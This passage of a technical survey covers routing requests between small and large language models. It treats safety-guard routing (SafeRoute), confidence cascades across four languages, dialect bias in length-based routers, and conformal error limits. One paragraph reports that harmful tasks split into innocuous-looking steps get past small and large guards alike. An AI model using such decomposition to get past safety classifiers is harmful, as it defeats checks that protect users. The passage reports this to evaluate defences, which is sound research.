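Routing could substantially improve on either guard alone. F1, the standard measure, combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of items needing a flag that got one, and its maximum is 1. On WildGuardMix, the small guard scored 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An oracle router would score 0.810 while using the large guard on only 5.09% of exchanges.

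SafeRoute performed about as well as the large guard alone, and it added less delay than rules based on the small guard's confidence. On WildGuardMix, matching the large guard gives about a quarter of the gain that an oracle router would.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lee and colleagues trained the router only on the training portion of WildGuardMix, then tested it on held-out WildGuardMix examples and on four other datasets. The table shows its F1 scores for finding the correctable errors. The confidence rule escalates whenever the small guard's confidence in its verdict is below about 89%. The last two columns use a different large guard, Granite-Guardian-3-8B, for which the team trained a new router.

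| Test set | Confidence rule, Llama | SafeRoute, Llama | Confidence rule, Granite | SafeRoute, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, exchanges (familiar) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only (familiar) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| ToxicChat | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| XSTest | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

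Many errors remain at these scores. If SafeRoute escalated exactly 86 WildGuardMix exchanges, a score of 0.54 would mean that it caught about 47 of the 86 correctable errors, missed the other 39, and escalated 39 exchanges unnecessarily.

F1 also depends on how common correctable errors are in each set, so the fairest comparison is between the two methods on the same row. On the familiar data, SafeRoute's average lead over the confidence rule was 0.22 with the Llama guard and 0.25 with Granite. On the four unfamiliar sets, the lead fell by about half, to 0.11 and 0.12, so the benefit of SafeRoute's training only partly carried over to new data. On OpenAI's moderation data, the confidence rule did better with both guards.

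A cut-off tuned to the data might also have improved the confidence rule and narrowed SafeRoute's lead. When Lee and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides the guard's raw scores by a constant, the rule's average routing F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.17. With only two possible verdicts, this method doesn't change how examples rank by confidence, so the drop must come from the fixed cut-off.

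### Labels, inputs and the supply of failures

SafeRoute's label suits its purpose better than RouteLLM's, but the two projects also differ in their tasks and inputs. People can mark a guard's yes-or-no answer as right or wrong, whereas many chat requests have no single right answer, and votes may be the best evidence available. RouteLLM's router takes only the request as input, while SafeRoute's uses information about how the small model processed it.

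The inputs may matter as much as the labels. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on records of which models had answered each request correctly. The best routers fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of an oracle router, and the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average. A tenfold increase in training data, to 302,371 requests, together with larger networks and more thorough training, added 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need part of a model's answer as input. Inputs also mattered in SafeRoute's tests, where a router that read the text through a separate language model, instead of using the small guard's internal state, fitted its training examples but did poorly on new ones.

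Even with good labels and inputs, a router needs enough failures to learn from. At the rate in WildGuardMix, 1,000 labelled exchanges contain about 51 correctable errors. If a better small guard cut the rate to 1%, they would contain 10, and the operator would need to label about five times as many exchanges to collect the same number of errors. Replacing either model also makes the old labels out of date, as with learning to defer. RouteLLM's coarser labels avoided this problem, since its routers worked on new model pairs without retraining.

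Routing may offer less benefit with newer small guards. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with only 0.3 billion parameters that averages 87.7 on a 100-point F1 scale for detecting harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model tested. Routing could still help when two guards have close averages. SafeRoute's two guards were only 0.035 apart on WildGuardMix, but an oracle router scored 0.105 above the better one. An operator has to compare the guards request by request to learn whether routing would help.

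Some harmful requests get past small and large guards alike. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests guards on harmful tasks split into steps that each look harmless. Versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters detected 15% to 17% of the tasks, even when they saw all the steps together. SafeRoute's rule would label most of the missed tasks 0, so a router that followed it perfectly would leave them with the small guard, and they would go undetected.

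Another design uses guards that specialize in different types of harm instead of guards of different sizes. The router in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) sends each conversation to one or more specialists, except for clearly harmless ones, which skip them all. This saves more computation than sending everything to a small guard, but a harmful conversation that the router misclassifies as harmless gets no specialist check.

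SafeRoute's label also treats all correctable errors equally, whether the small guard blocks a harmless question about a video game or lets a dangerous answer through. *RADE* (2026) argues that routers should account for the severity of a failure, and that a system should still be able to escalate after it has produced an answer. An operator could account for severity by giving missed harm more weight in training, like the w in the previous section. The router would then need enough examples of missed harm, which makes up only some of the 51 correctable errors in every 1,000 exchanges.

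## Confident errors and unequal escalation across languages and dialects

SafeRoute must be trained on labelled examples of the small guard's failures, which an operator may not have for every task and language. Escalating whatever the small model is least confident about needs no labels, but the theory described earlier shows that this rule can fail. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how often it fails on three kinds of task in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

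### The four-language experiment

The team paired a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). Even the "large" models are small enough to run on a phone, so the experiment tests the escalation rule rather than a real cloud service. All six models answered the same 1,762 multiple-choice questions in each language, which gave 42,288 answers. Of these questions, 900 tested reading comprehension, 658 tested knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects, and 204 asked for the topic of a text.

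The models did not write out their answers. Software read the probability that a model gave to each answer letter, took the most likely letter as the answer, and computed

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

If the small model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the margin between the top two is 0.20. If it gives the top two 90% and 5%, the margin is 0.85. The rule escalates the questions with the lowest margins first.

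A low margin is useful only if it indicates a correctable error. Hossen and colleagues measured this with an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correctable error has a lower margin than a randomly chosen question of any other kind. They also compared the rule with random escalation and with an oracle router. The table shows the results averaged over the four languages. The last column gives the gain in accuracy over random escalation when half of the questions go to the large model.

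| Task and family | Small model right | Large model right | Correctable errors | Shared failures | AUC | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, Qwen3 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 0.801 | +3.52 |
| Topic, Gemma 3 | 53.6% | 86.2% | 35.2% | 11.3% | 0.609 | +2.54 |
| Topic, Llama 3.2 | 57.4% | 83.2% | 30.6% | 12.0% | 0.704 | +5.63 |
| Reading, Qwen3 | 48.7% | 74.5% | 30.7% | 20.6% | 0.673 | +4.67 |
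| Reading, Gemma 3 | 39.0% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 21.7% | 0.589 | +2.73 |
| Reading, Llama 3.2 | 36.9% | 63.5% | 35.5% | 27.6% | 0.574 | +1.40 |
| Reasoning, Qwen3 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 15.4% | 63.8% | 0.499 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning, Gemma 3 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 17.9% | 66.3% | 0.488 | −0.99 |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.2 | 14.8% | 23.6% | 17.9% | 67.3% | 0.544 | +1.14 |

The mean AUC was 0.705 for topic classification, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510 for knowledge and reasoning, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the first two tasks, the rule beat random escalation with every model family, but it closed only 6% to 43% of the gap between random escalation and the oracle. On knowledge and reasoning, it did no better than random escalation with Qwen or Gemma. The gain with Llama was barely statistically significant, and it could be due to chance because it was one of nine such comparisons, with no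 correction for their number.

The AUC also varied by language within a task. Qwen's margin identified correctable reading errors fairly well in English (0.785) but much less well in Bangla (0.618). An operator who tested the rule only in English would have overestimated its performance in the other three languages.

### Confident errors and shared failures

The rule failed on the reasoning questions even though the large models could have corrected 15% to 18% of all answers. These correctable errors were not concentrated among the low-margin answers. When Hossen and colleagues sorted the answers into fifths by margin, the small Qwen model was wrong on 63% of the most confident fifth, Gemma on 77% and Llama on 86%. A cascade escalates these answers last, so most users would receive them with no second check. A product that warned users when the margin was low would not flag them either.

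Escalating the confident errors to the large models would have corrected only 16% to 22% of them. Both models in a pair failed on 64% to 67% of all reasoning questions, compared with 21% to 28% for reading and 11% to 12% for topics. The best pair answered about a quarter of the reasoning questions correctly when half of the questions were escalated. On such a task, declining to answer would be safer than using either model, but a rule that only ranks requests for escalation doesn't allow for that.

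The cause of the confident errors is uncertain, but one possibility is a bias toward a particular answer letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models four-option questions from MMLU and found that Llama-3.2-1B, one of the small models in the four-language experiment, answered "A" in 81% of its replies. When Ali rotated the options, the model was accurate if the right answer was "A" and worse than random guessing if it was any other letter. A model with this bias can give "A" a wide margin whatever the question. Hossen and colleagues did not test for the bias, but it is unlikely to explain the failures of Qwen and Gemma, because the Llama family's margins worked best on the reasoning questions and most other models in Ali's test had no such strong preference.

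The scoring method may have made the task harder too. The models had to choose a letter immediately, and the team switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the models couldn't work through the reasoning problems before answering. A small model that wrote out its steps might get more answers right, and its confidence might be a better guide to whether an answer is correct. The trained probes that Chuang and colleagues found reliable might also have done better than the margin, the only measure of confidence in this experiment.

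A second model can also repeat a first model's confident errors outside multiple-choice exams. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cascades of AI judges, in which a cheap first judge gives every verdict and a fallback judge reconsiders the doubtful ones. On six of seven sets of material, the first judge's confidence gave some indication of where it was wrong, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.70. But the fallback was most likely to repeat the errors in the first judge's most confident verdicts, repeating 80.5% to 92.8% of them. Raising the confidence threshold far enough to escalate those verdicts would therefore have corrected few of their errors.

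Agreement between two models can also make an error look confirmed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that they often coincided. On one collection of test results, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Overlap was greater between models with shared characteristics, such as a common developer. Hossen and colleagues always escalated within a model family, so they may have seen more shared failures than they would have by escalating across families. Overlap was also greater between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

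### Time and energy

Hossen and colleagues measured what escalation saves in practice by running 1,200 of the questions through each pair on two older server graphics chips, one question at a time. The small model processed every question, and the large one processed those with the lowest margins. The savings below are relative to using the large model alone. The last two columns show the delay that only the slowest 5% of questions exceeded.

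| Family | Time / energy saved, 25% escalated | Time / energy saved, 50% escalated | Slow-case delay, 50% escalated | Slow-case delay, large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 29.4% / 29.4% | 3.1% / 3.0% | 1.15 s | 1.08 s |
| Gemma 3 | 58.2% / 62.6% | 32.3% / 36.8% | 0.79 s | 0.91 s |
| Llama 3.2 | 27.5% / 26.3% | 0.9% / −0.5% | 0.80 s | 0.63 s |

At 50% escalation, the Qwen and Llama cascades saved almost no energy, and the Llama cascade used slightly more than its large model alone. The small models took about 41% as long as the large ones, so by the break-even formula in the first section, the saving should disappear when 59% of questions escalate. It disappeared sooner because questions with low margins tended to be long. At 25% escalation, the questions escalated under the rule for Qwen averaged 457 tokens, compared with 415 for a random choice, and random escalation used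 less energy in all three families.

Gemma's savings were larger partly because the team ran its large model at 32-bit precision, after it produced invalid numbers at the usual 16 bits. The higher precision made the large model unusually resource-intensive, which increased the relative savings from using the small one. The measurements also exclude network connections and the writing of long answers, both of which would matter when a phone escalates a request to a data centre.

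Sending fewer questions to the large model also reduced accuracy. With a quarter of questions escalated, the Qwen pair answered about 58% of the reading questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for the large model alone. Accuracy on topic classification fell much less, from 84.3% to about 81%. An operator who set one escalation rate for both tasks would save a similar share of calls to the large model on each but lose five times as much accuracy on reading.

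### Which languages reached the large model

The experiment ranked questions from all four languages together and escalated the half with the lowest margins, so a language with higher margins has fewer of its questions escalated. For Qwen on reading comprehension, 28.3% of English questions reached the large model, compared with 58.7% of Hindi ones. This 30.33-point gap was the largest among the nine combinations of task and model family, and the smallest was 3.43 points.

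English lost the most in this experiment, although the usual worry, which Elbakoury and colleagues share, is that routing will serve speakers of less widely supported languages worse. The table averages results over all nine combinations and compares the single ranking with equal quotas, under which the router ranks each language separately and escalates the same share of requests in each.

| Language | Share escalated, single ranking | Accuracy, single ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
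|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English users had less access to the large model, and their answers were 1.35 points less accurate than with equal quotas, but still by far the most accurate. English had the lowest escalation rate in only five of the nine combinations, while Bangla had the lowest in three and Urdu in one.

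A gap in escalation rates between languages can be justified. On the reading questions, the large Qwen model improved accuracy by 16 points in English and by 27 to 30 points in the other languages, so it made sense to escalate fewer English questions. The large Llama model improved accuracy more in English, by 36 points, than in the other languages, where it gained 23 or 24. Yet the single ranking still escalated only 41.9% of the English questions, compared with 67.7% of the Bangla ones, the highest share for any language.

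Llama's answers to the reasoning questions show how this can happen. The small model was right on 14% of the English questions, no better than in Urdu and slightly worse than in Hindi. But it was more confident in English, with higher margins, so fewer English questions were escalated to the large model. The large model would have added 19 percentage points of accuracy in English, compared with 5 in Bangla or Hindi.

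Equal quotas remove the gap in escalation by construction and have little effect on overall accuracy. In seven of the nine combinations, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the single ranking. In the other two, both involving Qwen, equal quotas lowered accuracy by 0.69 points on reading and raised it by 0.38 points on reasoning. Quotas would be slightly harder to apply in a live service than in the study, because a service cannot rank requests that have not arrived yet. It would need a separate threshold for each language, fitted to past traffic.

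Equal access to the large model does not produce equal accuracy. Equal quotas lowered the accuracy of the worst-served language in five of the nine combinations and raised it in only one. For Qwen on reading, that language's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.3%. On the same task, the small Qwen model answered 72.2% of the English questions correctly, while the large one answered 69.2% of the Bangla questions correctly. Bangla speakers would therefore have received less accurate answers than English speakers even if the router had sent every Bangla question to the large model and every English question to the small one. An operator who wants a minimum accuracy for each language has to set and test that target directly, as the methods in the next section do for chosen groups.

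### Making scores comparable across languages

Another remedy is to make a score mean the same thing in every language, so that a single threshold treats all languages alike. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, tested this on 3,000 mathematics problems in English and nine machine-translated languages. Qwen3-4B processed each problem, and small predictors used its internal state to estimate how likely each of eight model configurations was to solve it. The router then picked the configuration with the highest predicted chance of success after a penalty for cost.

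The team first trained the predictors on 2,100 English problems. In the other nine languages, the predictions for Qwen3-4B itself still ranked problems reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.729, but they missed its actual success rate by 12.5 points on average. Training on the same number of problems spread over all ten languages raised the AUC only to 0.741 but cut the average miss to 4.3 points. Training only on English therefore mostly hurt calibration in the other languages, which matters because the router compares predictions for different models.

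| Router, tested on all ten languages | Problems solved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| Trained on English, then recalibrated on ten languages | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Trained on ten languages | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Strongest model for every problem | 85.9% | 0% |

The English-trained router saved more than twice as much as either of the other two, but its solve rate was 5 points below the strongest model's. An operator watching only costs would miss that loss. Recalibration recovered most of it without changing how each predictor ranked the problems. The multilingual router's 0.7-point lead over the strongest model is within the margin of error, so its benefit is the 13% saving.

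Better routing did little for languages that the models handle badly. The strongest model solved 92.5% of the problems in English and 64.7% in Swahili, and no router can raise Swahili speakers' results above what the available models can do. Wang and colleagues tested commercial routers only with English requests, so their results don't show how the products treat other languages.

### Dialect and the length of a request

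A router can also treat people who use the same language differently, and equal quotas by language don't prevent that. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) audited a simple router that estimates a request's difficulty from its text. It sends the shortest third of requests to a model on the device, the middle third to an edge server (a computer near the user) and the longest third to the cloud. Koul set the boundaries using standard English, then checked whether requests with the same meaning but written in other ways were sent to a different tier.

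Non-standard English often leaves out short grammatical words. "When did the show air?" might become "When the show air?" in African American English, and people writing in a second language often drop articles and prepositions. The meaning stays the same, but the question is shorter, so a length-based router rates it as easier.

Out of 37,704 sentences by learners of English, the router put the learner's version in a weaker tier than the corrected version 1,272 times and in a stronger one 474 times. The difference is far too large to be chance, but about 95% of the sentences stayed in the same tier. The effect was larger on 279 factual questions that software had rewritten in two dialects. The router moved 24% of the African American English versions to a weaker tier and 15% to a stronger one. For Indian English, it moved 36% to a weaker tier and 12% to a stronger one. Factual questions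 tend to have similar lengths, so one missing word can move a question into a different tier.

Length was the only one of four signals with this consistent bias. When Koul used a standard readability formula instead, the learners' sentences moved up about twice as often as down (2,194 against 1,147), because mistakes and missing punctuation made them look more complex. An operator could therefore reverse the bias just by switching from length to the readability formula.

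Koul then had a model at each tier answer the 279 questions in all three forms.

| Tier and model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Edge, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Cloud, Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

The gap between dialects was widest for Claude Opus, the cloud model. It scored 8 points lower on African American English and 12 points lower on Indian English than on standard English, even though Koul had used it to confirm that the rewritten questions kept their meaning. Claude Opus was still far more accurate than the other models on every dialect, so escalation would help speakers of these two dialects a great deal, but it would also widen the gap between them and speakers of standard English.

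Koul found no significant harm from the routing itself. Users got 43.0% accuracy on questions in African American English, and would have got 42.3% if each question had gone to the tier assigned to its standard version. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Koul suggests that the questions were too short and too similar in length for the router to change the tier of those where the tier determined whether the answer was correct.

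This null result is weak evidence that such routing is harmless. Based on the averages in the table, moving 68 African American English questions down one tier should lose about 9 to 14 correct answers, a loss that a test on so few questions could easily miss. The reported percentages also correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 279, not out of the 68 or 101 questions that moved down, so they may include questions that moved up, whose gains would offset the losses. A test on longer and more varied requests could settle whether such routing does harm.

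The rewritten questions followed fixed rules and may not resemble what speakers of these dialects would type. Hossen and colleagues likewise used benchmark questions, so neither study observed live users, who can rephrase a request or give up after a bad answer. Koul checked that the weakest tier was realistic by running the same 1-billion-parameter model on a Samsung phone. On 37 of 40 questions, the phone and server copies were either both right or both wrong.

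Prompt length may play a smaller role in routing than Koul suggests by calling it the most common signal. Moslem and Kelleher list it as one of several simple measures of difficulty, alongside trained classifiers. Two gateways that pass applications' requests to language models give it little weight. In the guide to Bifrost's *Complexity Router*, prompt length makes up 10% of the score, and LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* lists the same default. In Bifrost, length can add at most 0.10 to the score, and a request needs 0.15 to leave the cheapest tier, so omitting an article from a prompt will seldom change where it is sent.

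Both gateways base most of their score on keywords, and the examples in their documentation are in English, such as "function", "architecture" and "step by step". In either system, two reasoning phrases are enough to send a request to the top tier. A user who asks in Bangla for a step-by-step explanation would not match these phrases unless the operator had added translations, and the request could go to the cheapest model. The confidence rule escalated Bangla more often than English, so the same user could fare better or worse depending on whether the operator chose keywords or confidence.

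## Setting a limit on routing errors

Operators can route requests with keyword rules or confidence thresholds, but neither guarantees a limit on the number of wrong answers. They usually tune a threshold on past requests and hope that it works as well on new ones. Uddin and Bauer (2026) choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit with a stated probability. Their paper, *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, comes from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL.

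### Choosing the threshold

The operator first picks two numbers. The limit α is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, there should be at least a 90% chance that the true error rate is 5% or less. Only correctable errors count, and the rate is a share of the requests that go to the small model:

violation rate = correctable errors sent to the small model / all requests sent to the small model

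The procedure has four steps.

1. Both models answer a collection of requests with known answers. The operator labels a request unsafe if only the large model gets it right, and safe otherwise.
2. A simple classifier, called the gate, trains on part of this collection. It learns to estimate from the text of a request how likely the request is to be safe.
3. The gate scores a separate part, the calibration set. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the requests that score at or above it, counts the unsafe ones among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true violation rate.
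4. The operator adopts the lowest threshold whose upper bound is no more than α. New requests that reach this score go to the small model, and the rest go to the large one. If no threshold qualifies, every request goes to the large model.

The upper bound, the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for chance variation in the sample. If 100 calibration requests reach a threshold and 10 of them are unsafe, the observed rate is 10%, but with δ = 0.1 the upper bound is 15%. That threshold would meet a limit of 20% but not one of 10%. Even if no requests are unsafe, it takes 45 of them to support a limit of 5%.

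The guarantee depends on the calibration requests and the live ones coming from the same source, so it no longer holds if the traffic changes, a problem covered in the next section. The gate doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, but a weak one reduces the savings because fewer requests can safely go to the small model.

### Tests with Mixtral and GPT-4

Uddin and Bauer tested the method on RouterBench, a public record of how 11 models answered the same questions. They paired Mixtral-8x7B with GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question, and set δ at 0.1. The questions were 7,450 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 14,042 exam questions from MMLU. They compared the method with ordinary tuning, which chose the lowest threshold whose observed violation rate was within the limit, without allowing for chance.

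| Test and limit | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Upper bound | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Everything to Mixtral | 100% | 35.4% | 97% |
| MMLU, 20% | Upper bound | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |
| MMLU, 20% | Everything to Mixtral | 100% | 21.6% | 97% |

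Uddin and Bauer's key finding is that ordinary tuning exceeded the limit on GSM8K and their method did not. Of about 1,118 test problems, ordinary tuning sent about 666 to Mixtral, with 211 violations where the limit allowed 200. An excess of only 11 could easily be chance. They also tested only one random division of the data, which can't confirm a guarantee that should hold at least nine times in ten.

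The limits were also loose. Sending every MMLU question to Mixtral gave a violation rate of 21.6%, so the gate had to prevent few violations to meet a limit of 20%. For every 1,000 MMLU questions, the method sent 903 to Mixtral and lost about 172 right answers that GPT-4 would have given. On GSM8K it lost about 103 per 1,000, compared with 189 under ordinary tuning, mainly because it sent fewer problems to Mixtral. An oracle router could have sent Mixtral 646 of every 1,000 problems and lost none, but the gate's AUC was 0.578, only slightly better than guessing.

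*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) tests a related method with a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, and a model that uses more computation to reason at length before answering. The method limits the total rate of wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both the method and a random mix of the two models met every target, but the method used 12% to 19% less computation.

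### Pairs of models with no useful threshold

For some pairs of models, no gate of realistic quality can meet the limit. Let π be the share of requests that are safe to send to the small model. A threshold can meet the limit only if the share of safe requests that the gate accepts is at least C times the share of unsafe requests that it accepts, where

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

Uddin and Bauer calculated C for ten small models paired with GPT-4. For Claude 2 on GSM8K, C was 0.17. When C is below 1, the operator could send every request to the small model and stay within the limit. For Code Llama 34B on MMLU, where only 26.8% of requests were safe, C was 10.92, so the gate would have to accept safe requests at about eleven times the rate of unsafe ones.

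They suggest that a simple gate will usually fail when C is above 2, as it is for six of the ten models on GSM8K and seven on MMLU. The formula is exact, but the cut-off of 2 is a rule of thumb, and they trained gates only for Mixtral. By the same formula, tightening the MMLU limit from 20% to 5% raises Mixtral's C from 1.10 to 5.2. The pair that saved 87% under the 20% limit would therefore probably save little at 5%.

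### Errors introduced by the search

The upper bound is valid for any single threshold chosen in advance. But in the fourth step, the operator tests many thresholds on the same data and keeps one that passes. Each threshold that is too lenient has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, so two independent tests of such thresholds would have up to a 19% chance of at least one false pass. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but it can still push the risk above δ.

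*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a search that avoids this problem. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time while the tests pass, and stops at the first failure. The search can end on a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold passes by luck, which has at most a 10% chance. The search has to start at a threshold that enough calibration requests reach, because a single safe request gives an upper bound of 90% on the error rate.

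Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) first developed the routing method for numerical prediction in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their proof relies on this kind of sequential test, but their search runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the most lenient threshold, skips those that fail, and accepts the first that passes. Uddin and Bauer use the same search for language models. They defend it on the grounds that the violation rate fell or stayed level at more than 99% of the steps as the threshold rose. But even if the rate fell at every step, each lenient threshold would still be tested, and could pass, before the search reached a sound one. The promised probability of 1 − δ is therefore proved only for a search that starts with the strictest threshold, not for the one they ran.

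In the earlier experiments, on 35 datasets, the measured violation rate exceeded a 10% limit in 7 of the 34 cases where the method sent anything to the cheaper model. With a 5% limit, it exceeded the limit in 36% of such cases. These figures do not disprove a 90% guarantee, because the guarantee also covers the many cases where the method sent nothing to the cheaper model, and because small test sets add noise. But they matter to an operator who wants to save money, since the router does that only when it sends requests to the cheaper model.

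Choosing the cheapest of several routers creates a similar problem. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, simulated an operator whose contract set a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests to answer. The operator tested the routers on one sample of requests and deployed the cheapest that met both terms. On new requests, 32% of these deployments broke the contract, by about 3 percentage points on average. More than half of the breaches came only from answering too few requests, so the 32% figure overstates the risk of wrong answers.

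A stricter procedure based on *Learn then Test* cut the share of broken contracts to 0.12%. It approved a router in 78% of cases instead of 92%, and the routers it approved cost more to run. Simply requiring a margin of 10 points on both terms did nearly as well, with 1.8% of contracts broken and a router approved in 86% of cases.

### What each limit counts

Two systems with the same 5% error limit can offer different guarantees, because the limit may apply to only the requests a model accepts or to all requests. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets 2 of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% if measured over the requests it accepts, but 2% if measured over all requests.

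*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) also measures errors against all requests. Each model in the cascade answers a multiple-choice question 16 times. The system discards answers that appear less often than a cut-off set from calibration data, and escalates the question unless exactly one answer remains.

| Method | Errors counted | As a share of | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and Bauer | Only the large model is right | Requests sent to the small model | α, with probability at least 1 − δ |
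| Dou and colleagues | Any wrong answer accepted as the only one remaining | All requests | 2α with two models, on average |
| Sun and colleagues | Any wrong answer that a model in the cascade accepts | All requests | α, on average |

Because this kind of limit applies to the average error rate across calibrations, some calibrations can exceed it if others fall below it. Sun and colleagues also reported their main results at a limit of 45%, and these provide little evidence about whether the method would be useful at 5%.

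Uddin and Bauer's limit excludes errors that both models would make. If both would give the same dangerous advice about a drug, the request counts as safe, because routing could not have prevented the error. This is a fair way to judge a router, but it doesn't show how often users will get a wrong answer. An operator can always meet such a limit by sending every request to the large model, but a limit on all errors may be impossible to meet. In a test that Elbakoury and colleagues describe, no trained router met the required quality on calibration data, so the system used its largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for every request. That model met the requirements of 67% of the tasks, below the target of 90%.

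### Failures concentrated in one group

Suppose 10,000 requests go to the small model under a limit of α = 0.05, which allows 500 failures. The failures could be scattered across all users, or they could be every request from one group of 500 people who each asked a single question. The violation rate is 5% in both cases.

The medication example in the first section is a case of this. The small model there fails only on one type of medication interaction, which accounts for 100 of every 10,000 requests. If all 10,000 go to the small model and the large one would have been right every time, the violation rate is 1%, well within the 5% limit. Uddin and Bauer's procedure adopts the lowest threshold that passes, so it would send almost everything to the small model, including the medication questions, even if the gate had learned to recognise them.

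Elbakoury and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to set a separate minimum quality for each segment, which is a kind of request or group of users that the operator wants to protect. If the medication questions had their own 5% limit, no threshold would meet it, so they would all go to the large model. The second is mandatory escalation, a rule that sends every request in a protected segment to the large model regardless of the gate's score.

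Unlike mandatory escalation, a segment minimum lets the small model take over once tests show that it is good enough. Elbakoury and colleagues write that an expensive model can be worse than a specialised small one in a narrow field, so a mandatory rule should rest on test results for that kind of request. Both remedies need software that recognises which requests belong to the segment. If it misses 10 of the 100 medication questions, those 10 users could still get wrong answers. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, most production systems already use mandatory escalation for some high-stakes requests. Their paper only proposes segment minimums, and its own cost analysis uses a single average.

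### Naming and sampling the segments

An operator has to think of a segment in advance to set a limit for it. Languages are an obvious choice, given the differences described in the previous section, but few people would list a particular type of medication interaction before it had caused trouble. An operator can search past errors for segments that do badly, but then needs fresh data to test their limits, because searching and testing on the same data can mislead, as it can when choosing a threshold. Even very small segments don't provide a guarantee for each individual request, which Dou and colleagues note is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

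Every segment also needs its own sample. Verifying one 5% limit with δ = 0.1 takes at least 45 requests, with no violations among them. If an operator wants 20 segment limits to hold together with the same 90% probability, the simplest method is to divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum to 104 requests per segment. If a segment makes up 1% of traffic, the operator would have to collect about 10,400 random requests to find 104 from that segment, but could grade only those. Because a sample of 104 passes only if it contains no violations, a segment with a true violation rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass only 12% of the time.

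Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested group limits on single models that decline to answer when unsure, a problem statistically similar to routing. They divided δ among groups defined in advance and required at least 30 calibration examples in each. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold based on the average exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. With group limits, two of the three models never exceeded the limits in 500 trials on a set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. A router with group limits would similarly send more requests to the large model.

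*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proves separate limits for each group in a system that can hand over a decision instead of acting. The same drawback applies, since having many groups or small ones loosens these limits and leaves fewer decisions to the system.

### Weighing errors by harm

All of these limits count errors regardless of their consequences. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that they label an answer with one minor mistake the same as a completely wrong one. *RADE* (short for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency") recommends routing by severity, which can reverse the order in which requests escalate. In the following example, the large model would prevent 80% of the small model's failures.

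| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small model fails | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Harm if it fails | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 0.2 | 20 |
| Expected harm that escalation prevents | 0.16 | 16 |
| Cost of escalation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

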